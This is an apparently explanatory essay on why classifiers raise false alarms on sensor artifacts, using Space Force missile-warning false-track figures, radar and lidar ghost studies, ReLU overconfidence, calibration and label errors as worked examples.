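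People easily confuse f with the share of alarms that are false. In the example f is 1%, but 92% of the alarms are false, because that share also depends on how many artifacts reach the classifier. On a road, the same classifier would have a much smaller share of false alarms. In Kopp and colleagues' recordings, about 11 apparently moving radar detections matched no moving object for each one that did. With perfect recall and an f of 1%, about 10% of the alarms there would be false.

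### The American missile-warning figures

Sodders (2023) gave figures for a much harder case in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, written for Space Systems Command, the part of the US Space Force that acquires its satellites. She reported that personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These figures imply about five real events a month (6,500/1,201), a base rate of 0.08%.

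At that base rate, most alarms from a classifier with perfect recall will be real only if it mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,200 false tracks (series of detections linked by a tracker) for targets. For nine in ten alarms to be real, it can mistake at most 1 in 10,800, and measuring a rate that low takes a very large test.

Five real events a month is far too few if the term covers every missile launch. General James Dickinson, then head of US Space Command, said the military had tracked more than 11,000 launches since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 (Everstine, *Spacecom*). That is hundreds a month, although Everstine does not name the sensors. A Lockheed Martin executive quoted in Futurism's *Tracking Missiles* put ballistic missile launches worldwide at more than 1,000 a year, or over 80 a month. So either Sodders uses "real event" in a narrower sense without explaining it, or the monthly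 total and the ratio describe different stages of the processing.

An older official figure gives a much lower ratio of false events to missiles. In 2016 an Air Force colonel said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, that the satellites tracked over 300 missile events and over 10,000 "events of interest" in a typical year. If every event of interest that was not a missile counts as false, there were about 32 false events per missile. A classifier that passed 1 in 1,200 of those false events would then have a precision of 97% instead of 50%. But operators may have wanted to follow many of those events for other reasons, so the two ratios may not measure the same thing.

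The ratio of 1,200 to 1 also comes from a team that was competing for funding to reduce it. It is still the best public figure for the problem the team set out to solve, and the calculations below use it. It may no longer describe the current system, because the satellites and software have both changed. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the last two DSP satellites retired in September 2026.

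Some of the false tracks may not be sensor artifacts. Albon mentions that DSP's infrared sensors also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions, which are real heat sources. Sodders does not break the false tracks down by cause.

Even the real events in these figures were not attacks on the United States. Nuclear attacks are far rarer than missile launches, so evidence strong enough to establish a launch may be much too weak to establish an attack. When Petrov reasoned in 1983 that a surprise attack was unlikely, he was in effect starting from low prior odds.

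### The False Track Reduction project

Anita McCorvey, whose office at Space Systems Command maintained DSP and its successor, SBIRS, led the team. In 2022 the team won the command's first "Fight Tonight" competition, in which staff proposed ways to improve existing systems quickly. The prize covered $3 million of the $5.4 million budget for the team's project, False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. Kane, in *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC's inaugural Fight Tonight Competition*, compared the project to a spam filter.

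The team proposed to train algorithms on operational data logs and add them to the existing system without disturbing its other processing. The algorithms would use dozens of features of each track, including motion, speed and altitude, to classify it as real or false in real time. These features should help identify glints, because a sunlit cloud hardly moves. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, which developed the software, also listed shape in an interview with C4ISRNET. He presumably meant the shape of the track, since a missile plume is only a point in the image.

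Sodders reports that, in a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 false and real tracks, the method could remove 80% of the false tracks without discarding any real event. At that rate, the published monthly load would fall from about 6,500 tracks to 1,300, or from roughly 217 a day to 43. But there would still be 240 false tracks for every real one, and precision would rise only from 0.08% to 0.4%.

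A filter that removes 80% of false tracks divides their number by five, but making half the alarms real requires dividing it by 1,200. That would take five such filters in a row, each removing 80% of the false tracks the previous one passed. This would be hard to achieve because the false tracks that survive the first filter are the ones that look most like missiles. The later filters would need new information, such as a view from another satellite.

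Accounts differ on what happens to a track that the software rejects. Sodders describes a system that reduces the number of false events presented to operators, while Stengel told C4ISRNET that the system would still show the operator a doubtful track to decide on. Only labeling rejected tracks hides no missiles, but it leaves the operator with 1,200 false tracks for each real one. Removing them reduces the workload, but any real missile the software rejects is then missed. The software could instead put doubtful tracks on a separate list, but the safety of that approach would depend on whether anyone had time to read it.

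Space Systems Command expected to accept the software for operations by March 2025. Reim also reported, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, that the software would enter use at the SBIRS ground stations that year. The Space Force does not appear to have announced that this happened, or to have published a false-track rate from operations.

Space Operations Command did accept other missile-warning software into service on 23 September 2025. The software processes data as part of FORGE, a ground system for SBIRS and later satellites. Space Systems Command promised better accuracy and faster detection in its announcement, which does not mention False Track Reduction. SciTec (2025), which developed the software, claims that machine learning has greatly increased the system's sensitivity but gives no figure for false tracks. FORGE may have absorbed or replaced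 Northrop's software, but that is a guess.

More sensitive sensors could make the problem worse. Stengel said they produce more false tracks. They can detect fainter missiles, but also fainter clouds and fires, and there may be many more of those. If so, the base rate falls, and precision falls with it unless the classifier also improves.

### What a record of no misses can establish

The claim that the filter discarded no real event depends heavily on how many real events the study contained. Suppose the filter's true miss rate is p. The probability that it passes n independent real events without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

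(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three. If there are no failures in n trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

Neither Sodders nor Kane reports how many of the 100,000 tracks were real. If the study had the same ratio of false to real tracks as operations, it contained about 83 real events (100,000/1,201). The miss rate could then be as high as 3/83, or 3.6%. At the implied rate of 65 real events a year, that would mean about two missed events a year. The 80% figure would be much more certain, because with nearly 100,000 false tracks, random variation would shift it by only about a quarter of a percentage point either way.

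The team may well have used a different mixture. If half the tracks were real, the upper bound on the miss rate would be only 0.006%. But at five real events a month, collecting 50,000 would take more than 750 years. The team could have reached that many only by simulating tracks, defining a real event more broadly, or counting several tracks from each launch.

Several tracks from one launch would not be independent trials. When two satellites follow the same missile, the filter will probably accept both tracks or reject both. If the 83 real tracks came from only 20 launches, the effective number of trials would be closer to 20, and the bound would rise to about 14%.

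The rule of three holds even if the developers lowered the classifier's threshold until every real track in the study passed, which would have made finding no misses inevitable. The threshold then lies at the lowest score of any real track, and the miss rate exceeds p only if all n tracks scored above the lowest-scoring fraction p of real events, which again has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This works only if the developers did not also use those tracks to train the classifier. If they did, the classifier might have memorised them, and the result would be weak evidence of how it would perform on the next launch.

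Even a valid bound applies only to future events that resemble those in the study. Stengel said that when countries introduce new weapons, engineers have to add them to the training scenarios. No number of successes with older missiles puts a statistical limit on the chance of missing a new type.

### Why accuracy and AUROC look good

Accuracy, the share of all candidates that a classifier labels correctly, is almost useless at this base rate. The table shows four classifiers, each applied to one real event and 1,200 false tracks.

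| Classifier | Recall | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0% | 99.92% | undefined |
| Passes 20% of false tracks | 100% | 80.0% | 0.4% |
| Passes 1% of false tracks | 100% | 99.0% | 7.7% |
| Passes 1 in 1,200 false tracks | 100% | 99.92% | 50% |

A program that never reports a missile has the same accuracy as the best classifier in the table. It is also much more accurate than a filter that removes 80% of false tracks and loses no missile, which is what Space Systems Command claims its filter does.

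Researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) instead of accuracy. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm probability as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A program that gives every track the same score gets 0.5, even though it can get high accuracy when targets are rare by labeling every track a non-target.

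AUROC does not depend on the base rate, because neither recall nor the false-alarm probability does. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.99 has the same AUROC whether false tracks are as common as real ones or 1,200 times as common. In the second case, there are 1,200 false tracks for each real track, and on average 1% of them, or 12, will score higher than the real one. An operator working down the list from the highest score would therefore examine an average of 12 false tracks before reaching the missile.

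Classifiers with the same AUROC can also perform very differently. Suppose one scores 99% of real events above every false track and the remaining 1% below all of them, while another scores every real event just below the top 1% of false tracks. Both have an AUROC of 0.99. The first can find 99% of real events with no false alarms, but the second reports at least 12 false tracks for every real event, so its precision never exceeds 1/13.

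A plot of precision against recall shows the difference if it uses the base rate expected in operation. A test set with equal numbers of real and false tracks can make precision look excellent. If a classifier has perfect recall and 99% precision on such a set, its f is 1/99. With 1,200 false tracks per real one, it would raise about 12 false alarms for each real event, for a precision of 7.6%. Developers can make this conversion for any test set if they know its composition, which is one reason the missing numbers for the Space Force study matter.

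### Correcting for rebalanced training data

The same problem affects a classifier's probabilities. A classifier trained on tracks in their natural proportions can achieve a very low error rate by calling every track false, and it may learn little about the few real ones. Developers therefore often rebalance the data by discarding most of the false examples, repeating the real ones or giving them more weight. The classifier then learns from data in which half the examples may be real, and its scores reflect that proportion. A score of 0.99 then means that 99% of similar tracks would be real if real and false tracks were equally common.

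Bayes' rule provides the correction. Let s be the classifier's score, πₜ the share of real examples in the training data and π the base rate in use. Converting the score to odds, dividing out the training odds and multiplying by the operational odds gives

corrected odds = [s/(1 − s)] × [π/(1 − π)] / [πₜ/(1 − πₜ)]

and the corrected probability is odds/(1 + odds). For balanced training data, the last term is 1. With 1,200 false tracks per real one, a score of 0.99 has odds of 99, which become 99/1,200, or 0.083. The probability that the track is real is therefore 7.6%. To reach 50%, the classifier would need a score above 0.999.

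The correction changes what a score means to an operator who has to act on it. An operator who reads an uncorrected 0.99 as near certainty will be wrong about 12 times in 13. Operators can also use the corrected figure to set a threshold based on how much harm misses and false alarms do. The correction does not make the classifier better at telling missiles from clouds, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. AUROC and the precision available at each level of recall therefore stay the same.

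The correction works only if the scores are accurate probabilities for the training mixture and rebalancing changed only the proportions of real and false tracks, not what each kind looks like. Discarding false tracks at random meets the second condition, but keeping only the most missile-like ones does not. The remaining examples then no longer represent the false tracks the system will encounter, so no single factor can correct the scores.

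The base rate can also change after deployment. Suppose a war makes real launches a hundred times as common while the number of false tracks stays the same. A balanced classifier's score of 0.99 would correspond to a probability of 89% instead of 7.6%. A system that still applied the peacetime correction would treat real missiles with that score as probable clouds.

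## Why a classifier can be confident about an artifact

Even with the right base rate, a learned classifier can give an artifact a target probability of 0.99 or more for three reasons, each with a different remedy. If the artifact matches a target in everything the sensor measures, only another measurement can separate them. If the artifact lies far outside the training data, the network may extrapolate to an extreme score, and the system needs a way to reject unfamiliar inputs. If the training data omitted artifacts or mislabelled them, developers need to add the missing artifacts or correct the labels.

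### When the artifact matches the target

A classifier returns the same score for identical inputs, whatever produced them. If the input consists of range, direction and radial speed, a third-order type-2 radar ghost produces the same input as a real pedestrian behind the wall. A larger network or more examples can't separate the two, so the classifier can only learn how often such an input comes from a pedestrian. Kraus and colleagues' staged recordings contained 17,502 groups of detections from pedestrians and 8,253 from ghosts. If the two kinds were indistinguishable, the best possible classifier would give every group a 68% probability of being a pedestrian.

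Overlap therefore makes errors unavoidable, but it doesn't by itself make a classifier overconfident, since 68% would be the correct figure. Overlap leads to high confidence only if the artifact is much rarer than the target it matches. If one such group in 100 were a ghost, the classifier would correctly give each group a 99% probability of being a target and would still misclassify every ghost.

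Whether an artifact overlaps with a target depends on what the sensor records. Kweon and Monga (2026), in *Target Induced Angle Grid Regularized Estimation for Ghost Identification in Automotive Radar*, estimate a signal's departure and arrival angles, which differ for second-order ghosts. In numerical experiments, their method estimated these angles better than an earlier one, especially when the signal was weak. But a third-order type-2 ghost's signal leaves and returns by the same route, so its two angles match and it still overlaps with a target.

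Lidar offers a clearer example. The detector that reported 68% to 76% of glass reflections as pedestrians received only a set of points. Ikeda and colleagues then trained a second network to examine the full waveform and remove the points it classified as ghosts, after which the same detector reported only 1.34% of the ghosts as pedestrians. The waveform therefore contained information that could separate most ghosts from people, and ordinary processing had discarded it. The 1.34% doesn't measure how many real pedestrians the filter removed.

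### A forced choice among known classes

Most classifiers compute a raw score z for each class and convert the scores to probabilities with a formula called softmax:

P(class k) = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Softmax divides by a sum over all the network's classes, so their probabilities always add up to 1. Only the differences between scores matter. If pedestrian scores 2 and vehicle scores −3, softmax gives pedestrian 99.3%. Scores of −40 and −45 give the same result, although they might mean that the input looks like neither.

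Bayes' rule has the same property when it covers only the known classes. Suppose a patch of lens flare has a probability density, which measures how common a value is within a class, of 10⁻²⁰ among images of pedestrians and 10⁻²⁴ among images of vehicles. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the flare a 99.99% probability of being a pedestrian, even though practically no pedestrian looks like it.

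Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a classifier can also be less confident about a real target than about an artifact. An input far from every class can get high confidence because it lies well to one side of the boundary between two of them, while a real example close to the boundary gets low confidence. A rule that accepts only confident predictions would then keep the flare and discard the pedestrian.

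Adding a background class lets the classifier assign probability to something other than the object classes, but the classifier still learns what background looks like from examples. If the flare resembles a pedestrian more than it resembles the empty road in those examples, the classifier will still label it a pedestrian.

### Extrapolation beyond the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a very common kind of network, built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), becomes almost certain about inputs far enough from its training data. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input.

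As an input is multiplied by larger and larger factors, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. From then on, each class score changes at a constant rate as the factor grows. Unless the leading classes have exactly the same rate, one class's lead grows without limit, and softmax turns that lead into a probability that approaches 1. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical linear parts in a region. Hein and colleagues consider such a match hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

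A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose a classifier receives only the brightness x of a point in an infrared image. In the training data, background points had a brightness of up to 2 and missiles between 4 and 5. A network with a single ReLU can separate them if the missile score leads the background score by

d(x) = 4 × max(0, x − 2) − 4

With two classes, softmax gives a missile probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

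| Brightness | Lead d | Missile probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | −4 | 0.018 |
| 3 (between the classes) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 (faintest missile in training) | 4 | 0.982 |
| 5 (brightest missile in training) | 8 | 0.9997 |
| 10 (glint from a cloud) | 28 | within one in a trillion of 1 |

The glint is twice as bright as any missile in the training data, which might make a person suspicious. The network gives it a higher probability than any real missile because the score it learned to separate the training examples keeps rising with brightness, even beyond the range of those examples.

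A common remedy for overconfidence, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by a constant. With a constant of 10, the glint's probability falls to 94% and the faintest missile's to 60%. The glint still gets a higher probability than the missile, and a brighter glint would again exceed 99%. Hein and colleagues conclude that no adjustment of this kind can solve the problem and that the network itself has to change. They contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to stored examples. Far from all the examples, a radial basis function network gives every class nearly the same probability.

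They tested the theorem on four image classifiers by multiplying the pixel values of random-noise images until the network gave some class a probability of 99.9%. This always worked. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for the other three. Most of the images were no longer valid, because their pixels exceeded the maximum brightness. The theorem applies only where inputs can grow without limit, but when the researchers brought the values back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still got more than 95% confidence.

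Confidence was lower on less extreme inputs. A classifier of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images, 83% on unscaled noise and 80% on photographs of house numbers. Hein and colleagues then trained it to give low confidence on noise, including the most misleading variations they could find. Its average confidence on noise fell to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, and its error rate on its own test images did not rise. But its average confidence on photographs of other kinds of object stayed at 76%. The artifacts that cause false alarms have structure and look like targets, so they are probably more like those photographs than like noise.

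Radar receivers and infrared detectors also have a maximum reading, and developers often compress the range of values before passing them to the network. Extrapolation can therefore explain confidence in a glint or an echo much stronger than anything in the training data, but it is a poor explanation for confidence in a ghost pedestrian, whose range, speed and size are all ordinary.

### What happens when the training data contain no artifacts

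A signal can lie well within the range of the training data and still get false confidence, because the data omitted one of its sources. Take the published missile-warning ratio of one real event to 1,200 false tracks. Suppose that a certain signal has a density of 1 among real missiles and 0.000001 among ordinary non-targets. If the training data contain no artifacts, these are the only two possible sources, and Bayes' rule gives

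odds = (1/1,200) × (1/0.000001) = 833

probability = 833/834 = 0.999

Now suppose that 1% of the non-targets in operation are artifacts, and that the signal has a density of 1 among them too. Its density among all non-targets is then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010001

and so

odds = (1/1,200) × (1/0.010001) = 0.0833

probability = 0.0833/1.0833 = 0.077

For each real missile, 12 artifacts (1% of 1,200) produce this signal as readily as the missile does, so only one such signal in 13 comes from a missile. A classifier that had learned its training data perfectly would still report 0.999.

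The artifacts account for nearly all of the 0.010001. Ordinary non-targets contribute only 0.000001, so collecting more of them would only make that figure more precise and support the same wrong answer.

Even rare artifacts can matter. If they make up one in 1,200 of the non-targets, half of the signals with this value are false. A training set of 1,000 randomly chosen non-targets would then have a 43% chance of containing no artifacts. Developers may also remove artifacts on purpose, for instance by discarding recordings with heavy glare as corrupted.

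Adding the artifacts to the training data with correct labels would lower the score to 0.077. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would then reject the 12 artifacts, but also the real missile that produced the same signal. Rejecting the artifacts while still detecting the missile requires a measurement on which they differ.

### Why calibration on clean data does not help

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that 90% of the candidates it scores at 0.9 are real. Developers check this on data they held back from training and adjust the scores if necessary. In the example, the held-back data would lack artifacts, just as the training data did. They would contain 833 real missiles for every non-target with this signal, so the score of 0.999 would pass the check.

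In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how far a detector's confidence can differ from its accuracy when conditions change. They used 71 recordings of the sea off Yantai, China, each about a minute long, made over three days in November 2022. The recordings contained cargo ships, steel buoys and an added simulated target. They trained a network on one recording and tested it on the other 70, then repeated this with seven other training recordings.

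If a detector is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so we can estimate its error rate without labels. For the simplest task, telling targets from clutter (unwanted echoes, here from waves), these estimates differed from the true error rate by an average of 32 percentage points. A more careful method, which counts the predictions below a confidence threshold set on held-out data, was off by 27 points. Both methods mostly underestimated the errors because the network stayed confident when it was wrong.

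The averages weight each band of true error rates equally, so a few recordings on which the detector did badly may strongly affect them, and the typical gap may be smaller. Waves are also real objects that return echoes, so the experiment is evidence about unfamiliar backgrounds and only indirectly about ghosts.

Zang and colleagues reduced the gap to about 2 points by comparing the detector's output with the proportions of targets and clutter in its training data. Suppose 20% of the training examples were targets, and in rough seas the detector calls everything clutter with 99% confidence. Its confidence alone would give an estimated error rate of 1%, but the comparison reveals a problem because about 20% of its detections should have been targets. The method assumes that targets remain about as common as they were in training. It would also be little use for very rare targets, because if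 one candidate in 1,200 is real, a detector that misses every target changes the proportions by only about 0.08 percentage points.

### Wrong labels and learned shortcuts

Training data that include artifacts can still mislead a classifier if the labels are wrong. In the missile example, if annotators labelled 6 of the 12 artifacts as missiles, 7 of the 13 signals would have that label. The classifier would then learn a 54% probability that such a signal is a missile, instead of 7.7%.

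Labelling errors are easy to make with radar. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection*, note that radar echoes have no obvious visual meaning, so annotators depend on signal processing and expert judgement, and even experts can be inconsistent about a weak target in heavy clutter. Some errors are random, some are more likely for weak echoes, and others affect particular classes, such as labelling a small vessel as a buoy.

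Networks tend to fit correctly labelled examples first and memorise mislabelled ones later, so some methods try to reduce the effect of label errors by relying on what the network learned early. This should work best when the errors are scattered. If annotators consistently label reflections in glass as pedestrians, the errors form a pattern that the network can learn as readily as a correct one.

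Perhaps more often, nobody labels the artifacts. In a typical driving dataset, annotators draw boxes around the objects, and everything outside the boxes counts as background. A ghost outside the boxes is therefore correctly labelled as background for the task of detecting pedestrians. But if ghosts are a tiny part of the background, mistakes on them barely affect the average error that training minimises. Without ghost labels, developers also can't measure those mistakes separately. According to Ikeda and colleagues, the widely used driving datasets KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo have no ghost labels.

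The detector that accepted most of the ghosts was trained on KITTI. The training data may have contained few ghosts, or it may have contained some that the detector couldn't tell from people using points alone. The published false-alarm rates don't show which explanation is correct or how confident the detector was.

An artifact can also score highly because it resembles something that happened to appear with a class in the training data. Zohrabi and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained mostly on dogs on grass, foxes among autumn leaves and wolves in snow. It can learn to use the background as a shortcut, and then confidently label a cat on grass as a dog. Similarly, if most of the missile launches in the training data were near sunlit clouds, a classifier could learn to treat such clouds as evidence of a missile. It would then raise false alarms on clouds alone, and might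 score a night launch too low.

### The same image with and without an artifact

To find out whether an artifact caused a confident prediction, researchers can remove it and run the classifier again. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, did this with 250 skin photographs that contained a ruler and 228 breast ultrasound images with annotations. They trained two types of network, five times each, on images without these artifacts. Then they covered each ruler or annotation with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and compared the predictions before and after.

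Anthony and Kamnitsas found that the ruler, though unfamiliar to the network, could raise its confidence to levels typical of ordinary images. The artifact's presence changed some diagnoses from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. The researchers suggest that a ruler or annotation can resemble brightness patterns the network has learned to associate with a diagnosis, and they also cite the theorem on ReLU networks.

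They also tested whether low confidence could identify the images with artifacts. The AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.56, close to chance. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks hardly helped, giving 0.50 to 0.56. The skin images are the fairer test because harmless moles make up 59% of them with or without a ruler. In the ultrasound images, normal scans make up 23% of those without annotations and 3% of those with them. For the skin images, the AUROC was 0.49 with one type of network and 0.52 with the other.

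The edited images only approximate what the camera would have recorded without the ruler, and the edit itself may affect a prediction. Rulers, unlike radar ghosts and sunlit clouds, also don't resemble the classifier's target. But if a ruler can raise confidence, there is little reason to expect an artifact that resembles the target to lower it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) conclude from the earlier study that artifacts that correlate with a class are harder to detect by confidence.

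Confidence did help somewhat to identify wrong diagnoses, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.66. When Anthony and Kamnitsas kept only the more confident predictions, accuracy improved, but the proportion of images with artifacts hardly changed. Among the remaining images with artifacts, a larger share of the diagnoses were correct only because the artifact, a ruler, was there. Counting correct diagnoses would have shown an improvement, even though those diagnoses would be wrong without the ruler.

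## Training classifiers to recognise artifacts

If a classifier mistakes artifacts for targets because its training data lacked them, developers can collect and label artifacts, then retrain it. Published experiments suggest that this works fairly well for familiar kinds of artifact, but it also makes the classifier reject some real targets. Few researchers have tested their classifiers on kinds of artifact that were missing from the training data.

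### Using artifacts in training

The most direct method is to give artifacts a separate class, so that a radar network, for example, labels each point as pedestrian, ghost or background. Softmax makes the class probabilities sum to 1, so a higher probability for "ghost" leaves less for the other classes. This suits a radar point, which belongs to only one class, but a stretch of gravitational-wave data can contain both a glitch and a merger. *GSpyNetTree-O4* (Álvarez-López, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier whose earlier softmax version labelled more than 60% of the mergers that overlapped with glitches as glitches only. The new version computes each class's probability separately from its raw score z, as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so the glitch and merger probabilities can both be high, or both be low if the input looks like neither.

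Class weighting makes mistakes on rare artifacts count more. It multiplies the error on each example by 1/(c × s), where c is the number of classes and s is the class's share of the examples. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar* (Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues, 2020) used 27.5 million radar points, of which about 51,000 were ghosts. With three classes, a ghost point gets a weight of 180 and a background point 0.34, so one mistake on a ghost counts as much as 530 on the background. Weighting affects the scores in the same way as rebalancing the data, so the scores need the same correction for the base rate. It adds no variety, because the network still learns from the same 51,000 ghost points.

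In hard-negative mining, developers run a trained classifier on data believed to contain no targets, collect the examples it scores highest, and train it again with those examples labelled as non-targets. This concentrates the training on the artifacts that the classifier mistakes for targets. But if the data contain a real target that nobody noticed, it will probably score highly too, and the developers will label it as an artifact.

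In *Machine Learning to assess astrophysical origin of gravitational waves triggers*, Mobilia and Guidi (2025) trained a random forest (an average over many decision trees) to separate simulated mergers from noise that an existing search program had reported as a candidate in both LIGO detectors. This noise in effect supplied hard negatives. They used 58,281 examples of each class for the first half of the third observing run. At low false-alarm rates, the forest found slightly but consistently more mergers than the program's own ranking did. They drew the training and test examples at random from the same months, so this result doesn't show how well the forest would do in a later run with different noise.

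Developers can also create synthetic training examples that contain artifacts. Ikeda and colleagues consider this impractical for lidar ghosts, because the driving simulator CARLA does not model laser pulses that bounce more than once and the rendering program Mitsuba needs extensive tuning for outdoor scenes. Gravitational-wave researchers have an easier task, because they can add the calculated signal of a merger to a recording of a real glitch.

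### The Radar Ghost experiments

The Radar Ghost dataset, which Kraus and colleagues published in 2021, contains 71 minutes of recordings, divided into 111 sequences from 21 scenarios. In each sequence, sensors on a parked car recorded a pedestrian or cyclist who moved away past a reflecting surface until out of sight and then returned. Of about 35 million radar points, annotators labelled some 600,000 as real objects and 100,000 as ghosts, using a tool that calculated where each wall should produce a ghost. The 28 test sequences came from scenarios not used to train the network, so the surroundings were new, but the sensors and the kind of staging were the same.

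To get scenes with several people, the researchers also overlaid two to five recordings of the same scenario, which was possible because the car did not move. The overlays can't reproduce one person blocking or reflecting another's echo.

The network, a version of the 2017 design PointNet++, labelled each radar point using 0.3 seconds of data. Kraus and colleagues trained it with either no ghost class, one ghost class or three. The table gives its F1 scores in per cent. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

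| Classes besides background | Real objects | Ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| Real objects only | 95.4 | none |
| Real objects, one ghost class | 91.4 | 72.8 |
| Real objects, three ghost classes | 93.8 | 71.6 (second-order, type-1); 61.0 (second-order, type-2); 52.3 (third-order, type-2) |

The drop from 95.4 to 91.4 means that errors nearly doubled relative to correct labels. For every 100 real points that the network labelled correctly, it made about 10 errors without a ghost class and 19 with one, counting both missed and false points. Some of the extra errors are probably real points that it labelled as ghosts, which it could not do without a ghost class.

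With three classes, mistaking one kind of ghost for another counts as an error, though this would hardly matter for a car. Third-order ghosts had the lowest score, as expected from the geometry. The network may have recognised about half of them by their weaker echo or by the real person moving in step with them, but the experiment did not test these clues separately.

A car brakes for objects, so the results for whole objects matter more than those for points. Kraus and colleagues grouped the points with either a clustering program or a trained network, then measured average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve in one number. Adding a ghost class lowered average precision for real objects from 87% to 78% with the clustering program and from 87% to 80% with the network. For ghosts, it was 55% with the clustering program and 57% with the network. On this evidence, the ghost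 class made the detector considerably worse at its main task of detecting real objects.

Kraus and colleagues also report that ghosts caused 40% to 60% of the false detections made by detectors trained without ghost labels, although the figures in their table add up to between 36% and 59%. The share depended on the grouping method and on whether the detector had to distinguish pedestrians from cyclists. Second-order type-1 ghosts caused the largest share, up to 37% of all false detections, perhaps because each looks like a second person just beyond the first. Third-order ghosts caused only 3% to 7%. All these shares come from scenes chosen for their reflections.

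The team's 2020 experiments appear consistent with this, although ghosts accounted for only 7.9% of one detector's false positives. Kraus and colleagues had labelled only third-order type-2 ghosts at that time, so any second-order ghosts counted as background. The 7.9% therefore corresponds roughly to the 3% to 7% in the later study.

The 2020 experiments are also better evidence on whether ghost labels reduce false alarms, because they compare the same detector with and without them. A detector that had to distinguish pedestrians from cyclists mistook 1,268 ghost points for real ones without ghost labels and 658 with them, nearly half as many. But a simpler detector with a single class for both made only 603 such mistakes without ghost labels and, calculated from the published rates, about 720 with them. The labels therefore seem mainly to have reduced errors that arose when the detector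 had to separate pedestrians from cyclists. They harmed the detection of real objects less than in 2021. Real-object F1 in the simpler detector fell only from 94.9 to 94.5, and about 1% of real points were labelled as ghosts.

In Kraus and colleagues' 2021 study, removing the Doppler measurement, which gives each point's radial speed, reduced F1 to about 15 for second-order type-1 ghosts and below 5 for both type-2 kinds. F1 for real objects also fell, to about 60, and the network labelled most of the ghosts as background. Speed therefore probably helped the network mainly to find moving things among the stationary points, which made up about 98% of the data, rather than to tell ghosts from real objects. Finding moving things is easy when the car carrying the radar is parked, because any point with a Doppler shift must be moving or come from something that is.

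For *Ghost Target Detection in 3D Radar Data*, Chamseddine, Rambach and colleagues used radar data from a car driving on city streets, on highways and in tunnels. Their program labelled 9,321 frames automatically, treating a radar point as real if it lay within a metre of a surface measured by lidar, and as a ghost otherwise. On a hand-labelled sample, 93% of the labels were correct. The errors may follow a pattern, because radar can detect a car hidden behind another when the signal reflects off the road, and the program would label the hidden car a ghost. The most helpful inputs to the network were the speed and rate of turn of the car carrying the radar. This makes sense, because the second-order ghosts of stationary objects appear to move only when that car does.

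Newer radar work has mostly taken other approaches, and there seems to be no published score from 2025 or 2026 on the Radar Ghost test scenes. Kweon and Monga identify ghosts from a model of the signal's angles instead of learning a ghost class. *Ghost Points Matter* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the paths of ghost points in road tunnels and moves each point to the position of the vehicle that caused it. The system detects vehicles with an average F1 of 93.7%, even when some are hidden from direct view. That figure measures vehicle detection, so it can't be compared with the 72.8 for ghost points, but it shows that a ghost can be useful evidence once its path is known. The 2021 results still seem to be the most detailed public measurement of a learned ghost class in radar, though a current network might do much better.

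For lidar, Ikeda and colleagues trained their waveform network with four classes: object, glass, ghost and noise. Noise made up most of the data, so they used focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. The network found 75% of the ghost returns in the waveforms and removed 92% of the ghost points from the final point cloud. They had first trained it to reconstruct hidden parts of waveforms, which needs no labels. Without that step, it found 70% of the ghost returns. Unlabelled recordings may therefore reduce the need for labelled ghosts, though not by much in this case.

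### Telling mergers from glitches

Gravitational-wave researchers have far more labelled artifacts than radar engineers do. In the Gravity Spy project, volunteers and a classifier sort glitches by appearance. The project identified about 280,000 glitches with at least 95% confidence in the two LIGO detectors during the third observing run, which lasted about a year. Researchers confirmed 79 mergers from the same run.

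In *CoBiTS*, VanDyke, Wu and Bose (2025) trained a network to examine data from a single detector, for use when a second detector is off or records too weak a signal. They collected 18,630 real glitches (6,972 blips and 11,658 cases of scattered light). They also simulated mergers with total masses of 50 to 120 suns, adding some to quiet data and others to data with glitches. CoBiTS computes separate scores for a merger and a glitch.

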